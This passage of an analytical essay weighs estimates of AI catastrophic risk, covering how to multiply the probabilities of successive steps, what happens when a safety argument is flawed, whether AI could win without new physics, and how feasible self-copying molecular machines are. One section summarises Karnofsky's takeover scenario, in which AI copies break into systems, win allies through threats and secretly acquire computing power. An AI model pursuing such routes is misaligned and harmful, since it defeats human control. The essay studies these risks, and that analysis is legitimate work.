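*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. It notes that governments have to set priorities, and that they spend little time worrying about an alien invasion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a similar objection with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it in cold weather. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, but the managers still had to judge the risk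 to decide whether to launch.

That is a good reason not to ignore a danger just because its probability is uncertain. But the *Challenger* engineers knew which part might fail and had seen damage to the same kind of seal after earlier flights. Nobody has seen a comparable warning sign of a weapon based on unknown physics.

### Multiplying the steps

Another way to argue that the danger is small is to estimate the chance of each step and multiply. Leave out the motive and suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the other four steps has a 34 per cent chance: a usable effect exists, an AI can find it, someone can build a device with it, and the device can kill on a large scale before people understand it. Multiplying gives

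0.34⁴ ≈ 1.3 per cent

This is correct only if learning that one step is true tells us nothing about the others. But nature might be full of powerful effects that are easy to exploit, which would make every step more likely to be true. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that such effects are common and an 80 per cent chance that they are scarce.

| | Effects are plentiful | Effects are scarce | Overall |
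|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living in this world | 20 per cent | 80 per cent | |
| Chance of each step | 90 per cent | 20 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Chance of all four steps | 66 per cent | 0.16 per cent | 13 per cent |

Each step still has a 34 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all four is now about ten times higher. Nearly all of that chance comes from the world with plentiful effects. Finding out which kind of world we live in is therefore more useful for estimating the risk than studying the individual steps.

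One step being true can also make another less likely. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a usable unknown effect exists, and that half of all usable effects are easy to build a device with. Multiplying the two gives 25 per cent. But people have probably already found most of the effects that need only ordinary equipment. If only 1 in 20 of the undiscovered ones is easy to build with, the chance falls to 2.5 per cent. The same problem arises with magnetic monopoles, because the properties that would make them destructive would also make them easier to detect.

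Jenner, commenting on a survey-based calculation of AI risk, gives a further reason to distrust the result of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. People often answer close to 50 per cent because anything else feels overconfident, and they forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Five steps that must all happen, at 50 per cent each, give a disaster a probability of about 3 per cent. If the same people were asked about five independent routes to disaster, any of which would be enough, and again answered 50 per cent each time, the result would be about 97 per cent, because the question was divided up differently.

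In 1933 a sceptic could have broken the atomic bomb down into steps in this way. Some element would have to release extra neutrons when its nuclei split, people would have to be able to collect enough of it, a bomb would have to hold together long enough to explode, and a government would have to pay for the work. Giving each step a 50 per cent chance would have put the chance of a bomb at about 6 per cent. The bomb worked, but it is only one case, and we remember it because it worked. Many other ideas, such as muon fusion, failed at some step.

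### When the safety argument is wrong

Physicists sometimes give extremely low figures for the chance of a disaster, and effective field theory leads to similarly tiny figures for the effects of heavy unknown particles. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why we shouldn't take such figures at face value. The probability an expert calculates is the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound, but that argument may contain a mistake.

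Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

*P*(X) = *P*(X | A) × *P*(A) + *P*(X | not A) × *P*(not A)

The first term is the chance of disaster with a sound argument, and the second is the chance of disaster with a flawed one. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, and there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, there is a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The total is

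10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise calculation would hardly change the result. Checking whether the argument is right would be more useful.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time when they give a drug, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Physics papers may be more reliable, but they can also be more complicated. One argument that strangelets would not destroy the Earth gave a risk of less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year and needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance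 of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent.

A calculation can go wrong because of an arithmetical slip, an unsuitable model or a false theory. Ord and colleagues illustrate the last of these with Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, when it is about 4.5 billion. Kelvin calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool, but he did not know about radioactivity, which heats it from inside. Geophysicists have since found that his larger mistake was to assume that heat moves through the deep Earth only by conduction, when slowly rising hot rock also carries it. The example still shows that a great physicist can be confidently wrong, both because of a mistake he could have corrected and because of something nobody yet knew about.

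The formula therefore gives us reason to doubt anyone who dismisses a danger with near certainty. If you are 99 per cent sure of Carroll's argument that the laws of everyday physics are complete, you would also have to be almost certain that no usable new force would exist if he were wrong before you could put the chance of one at one in a billion.

But the formula gives little support for a high figure. The second term can never exceed *P*(not A), so a one in a thousand chance that an argument is flawed can add at most one in a thousand to the risk. It will usually add far less. Even if Carroll's argument were flawed, there would still have to be a force it had missed, and an AI would have to find that force and turn it into a weapon. The formula doesn't supply the chance of disaster if the argument fails. If that chance is 1 per cent, and the argument has a 1 per cent chance of failing,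 the second term is 1 in 10,000. If the chance of disaster is instead one in a million, the term is 1 in 100 million.

The possibility that an argument is flawed also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 99 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk would be 20 per cent in that case, the overall risk is about 91 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of a flaw, it would be about 60 per cent.

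The best way to reduce the second term is to find another safety argument that does not depend on the first argument. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The limit on the energy stored in chemical bonds does not depend on collider results, so the two arguments together are stronger than either alone. They are not fully independent, though, because both rely on quantum mechanics.

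### When a tiny chance matters

Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone can be a serious risk, because in a world of 8 billion people it equals 8,000 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to criticise the safety case for the LHC. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the case was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure, although they stressed that their numbers were only illustrative.

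This reasoning seems to count against even harmless acts, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do that, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world. The two possibilities cancel out, leaving no reason to choose one over the other.

An unspecified physical effect is partly like the pencil. It might provide a weapon, but it might equally provide a defence or a cheap source of energy. These possible harms and benefits cancel out less well if an AI or a government is searching specifically for weapons. Defenders with a similar AI could search for defences, but they may need to know about the weapon first.

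In a related problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, someone makes an absurd threat so large that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that this is not a real problem for AI, because people's estimates of the chance of disaster are far from minute. That is true for AI as a whole, but the chance of a disaster caused by unknown physics is only part of that total and could be very small. The larger estimate therefore doesn't show that this particular danger is important.

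### Could AI win without new physics?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in his 2022 essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" that AI systems could defeat humanity without being much smarter than people, mainly because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so whoever trained the first AI that could do everything a skilled person can would have enough computing power to run a great many copies immediately.

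Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so the computing power used for training could run

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million copies

for a year. That is around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. These inputs are uncertain, and running the model ten times less efficiently would leave 32 million copies, but that is still far more people than any army has.

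Karnofsky imagines the copies using methods that people already use, none of which depend on unknown physics. They could earn money, break into computer systems, and win over human allies with payments, threats or promises. They could also secretly acquire their own computers and put them somewhere safe from attack. He asks whether the AIs could win if they all worked together against us, and leaves aside whether they would want to. The copies might not cooperate, and people might notice early and cut off their power.

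How much unknown physics adds to the danger depends on how well people could otherwise defend themselves. Suppose a hostile superintelligence would have an 80 per cent chance of winning by ordinary means and, independently, a 5 per cent chance of finding a decisive new effect. Its total chance would be

1 − (0.2 × 0.95) = 81 per cent

Unknown physics hardly matters if a superintelligence is already very likely to win by ordinary means. But if good defences had reduced that chance to 5 per cent, and unknown physics raised the total to about 10 per cent, it would account for half of the danger. So it matters most to people who plan to build a superintelligence and control it by blocking every method they can think of. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he criticises plans that rely on knowing the limits of something smarter than us. He says unknown possibilities add little to his own advice,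 because he already opposes such plans.

### Machines built from single molecules

Molecular machines are an intermediate case. Known physics appears to permit them, and cells are full of natural ones, but nobody has built the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that tiny machines could build things by holding reactive molecules and pressing them into exact positions. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift until they happen to collide.

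The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who support the idea, describes a factory that might fit on a desk. It would need electricity, cooling and a simple gas such as propane, and would make objects from diamond-like material with every atom in its intended place. It would be very different from a free-living machine that spreads like a germ, though it might be able to make one.

A machine that copied itself would remove the need for large factories. A one-cubic-micron machine would weigh roughly 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. If a population starting from one such machine doubled daily, it would weigh about a kilogram after 50 days and about a million tonnes after 80, provided it did not run out of energy or materials.

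Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that Drexler's machines could not work. He said the "fingers" needed to control each atom would be too fat to fit into the available space, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already assemble molecules precisely. Each had a point. Ribosomes show that molecular assembly is possible, but they work in water and build proteins, so they do not show that a machine could build diamond.

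*Grey goo is unlikely* gives other physical reasons to doubt that self-copying machines could outdo living things. Many 3D printers melt their material, but a microscopic machine could not keep one part of itself much hotter than the rest. Needing rare ingredients would also slow its growth, just as a shortage of iron often limits algae and bacteria. A machine made mostly of carbon would avoid that problem, but if it took its carbon from the air, it would need a lot of energy to separate the carbon from oxygen.

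titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, reviewed how far researchers had got with building diamond in this way. Experimenters in Japan had shown in 2003 that the tip of a microscope could pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, using mechanical force alone. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle later designed a set of nine molecular tools for working with diamond, but they tested them only in computer simulations. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, then led a project to try some of the ideas in the laboratory. His team managed to flip pairs of silicon atoms from one position to another, which is a long way from building with carbon.

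titotal, who consulted Moriarty for the review, found that research on the method had largely stalled without producing even a simple diamond structure. He thought it very unlikely that an AI could quickly turn it into a working weapon. His review is good evidence that the technology is not nearly ready. It is weaker evidence that it is impossible, because only a few groups ever worked on it and they had little money.

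### Would they work the first time?

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an AI would need years of experiments in good laboratories before it had a working nanobot. The AI might try to hide these experiments inside harmless-looking research, but most of what it needed to know would be specific to molecular machines, so it would learn little from experiments on anything else. It might instead modify living cells, which already copy themselves, but getting the cells to exchange information and carry out complicated instructions would be another large research project.

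One reply beneath the essay compares this to protein folding in 2008, when sceptics thought the forces in a protein were so numerous and so delicately balanced that even a superintelligence could not predict its shape. AlphaFold, which is not a superintelligence, later predicted the shapes of most proteins. The reply adds that a designer has an easier task than AlphaFold, because it can choose only molecules that fold predictably.

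The comparison with AlphaFold is a good reason not to call a problem unsolvable just because it looks complicated. But AlphaFold was trained on measured protein structures, and nobody has measured structures for diamond-building machines. Predicting a machine's shape also would not be enough, since its parts have to move and react together.

A machine with many parts is much less likely to work the first time. If it has 100 parts and each has a 99 per cent chance of working as designed, the chance that they all work is about 37 per cent. An AI that tried ten independent designs with those odds would have about a 99 per cent chance that at least one works. If each part has only a 90 per cent chance, the chance that they all work falls to about 0.003 per cent, and trying ten designs would hardly help. Spare parts and designs that tolerate errors would improve the odds, but the AI would need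 to know which errors to expect.

Another commenter quotes Drexler's observation that engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. Engineers still look up the strength of a particular steel in a table, or pull a sample until it breaks, rather than calculate it from the laws of physics. Drexler uses this to show that engineers can succeed with incomplete knowledge, and an AI could likewise make its designs stronger than necessary. However, the figures in the table come from earlier tests, and nobody has done those tests for most of the parts of a molecular machine.

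The essay lists several developments that would weaken its own conclusion, including factories that can make new products without major changes, robots that can do most laboratory work, and quantum computers that can simulate larger molecules. It also points out that an AI would not need molecular machines to kill most people, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could do that. But such a disaster would leave nobody to run the power stations or make new chips. To survive, an AI would first need another way to maintain its hardware, and ordinary robots might be good enough.
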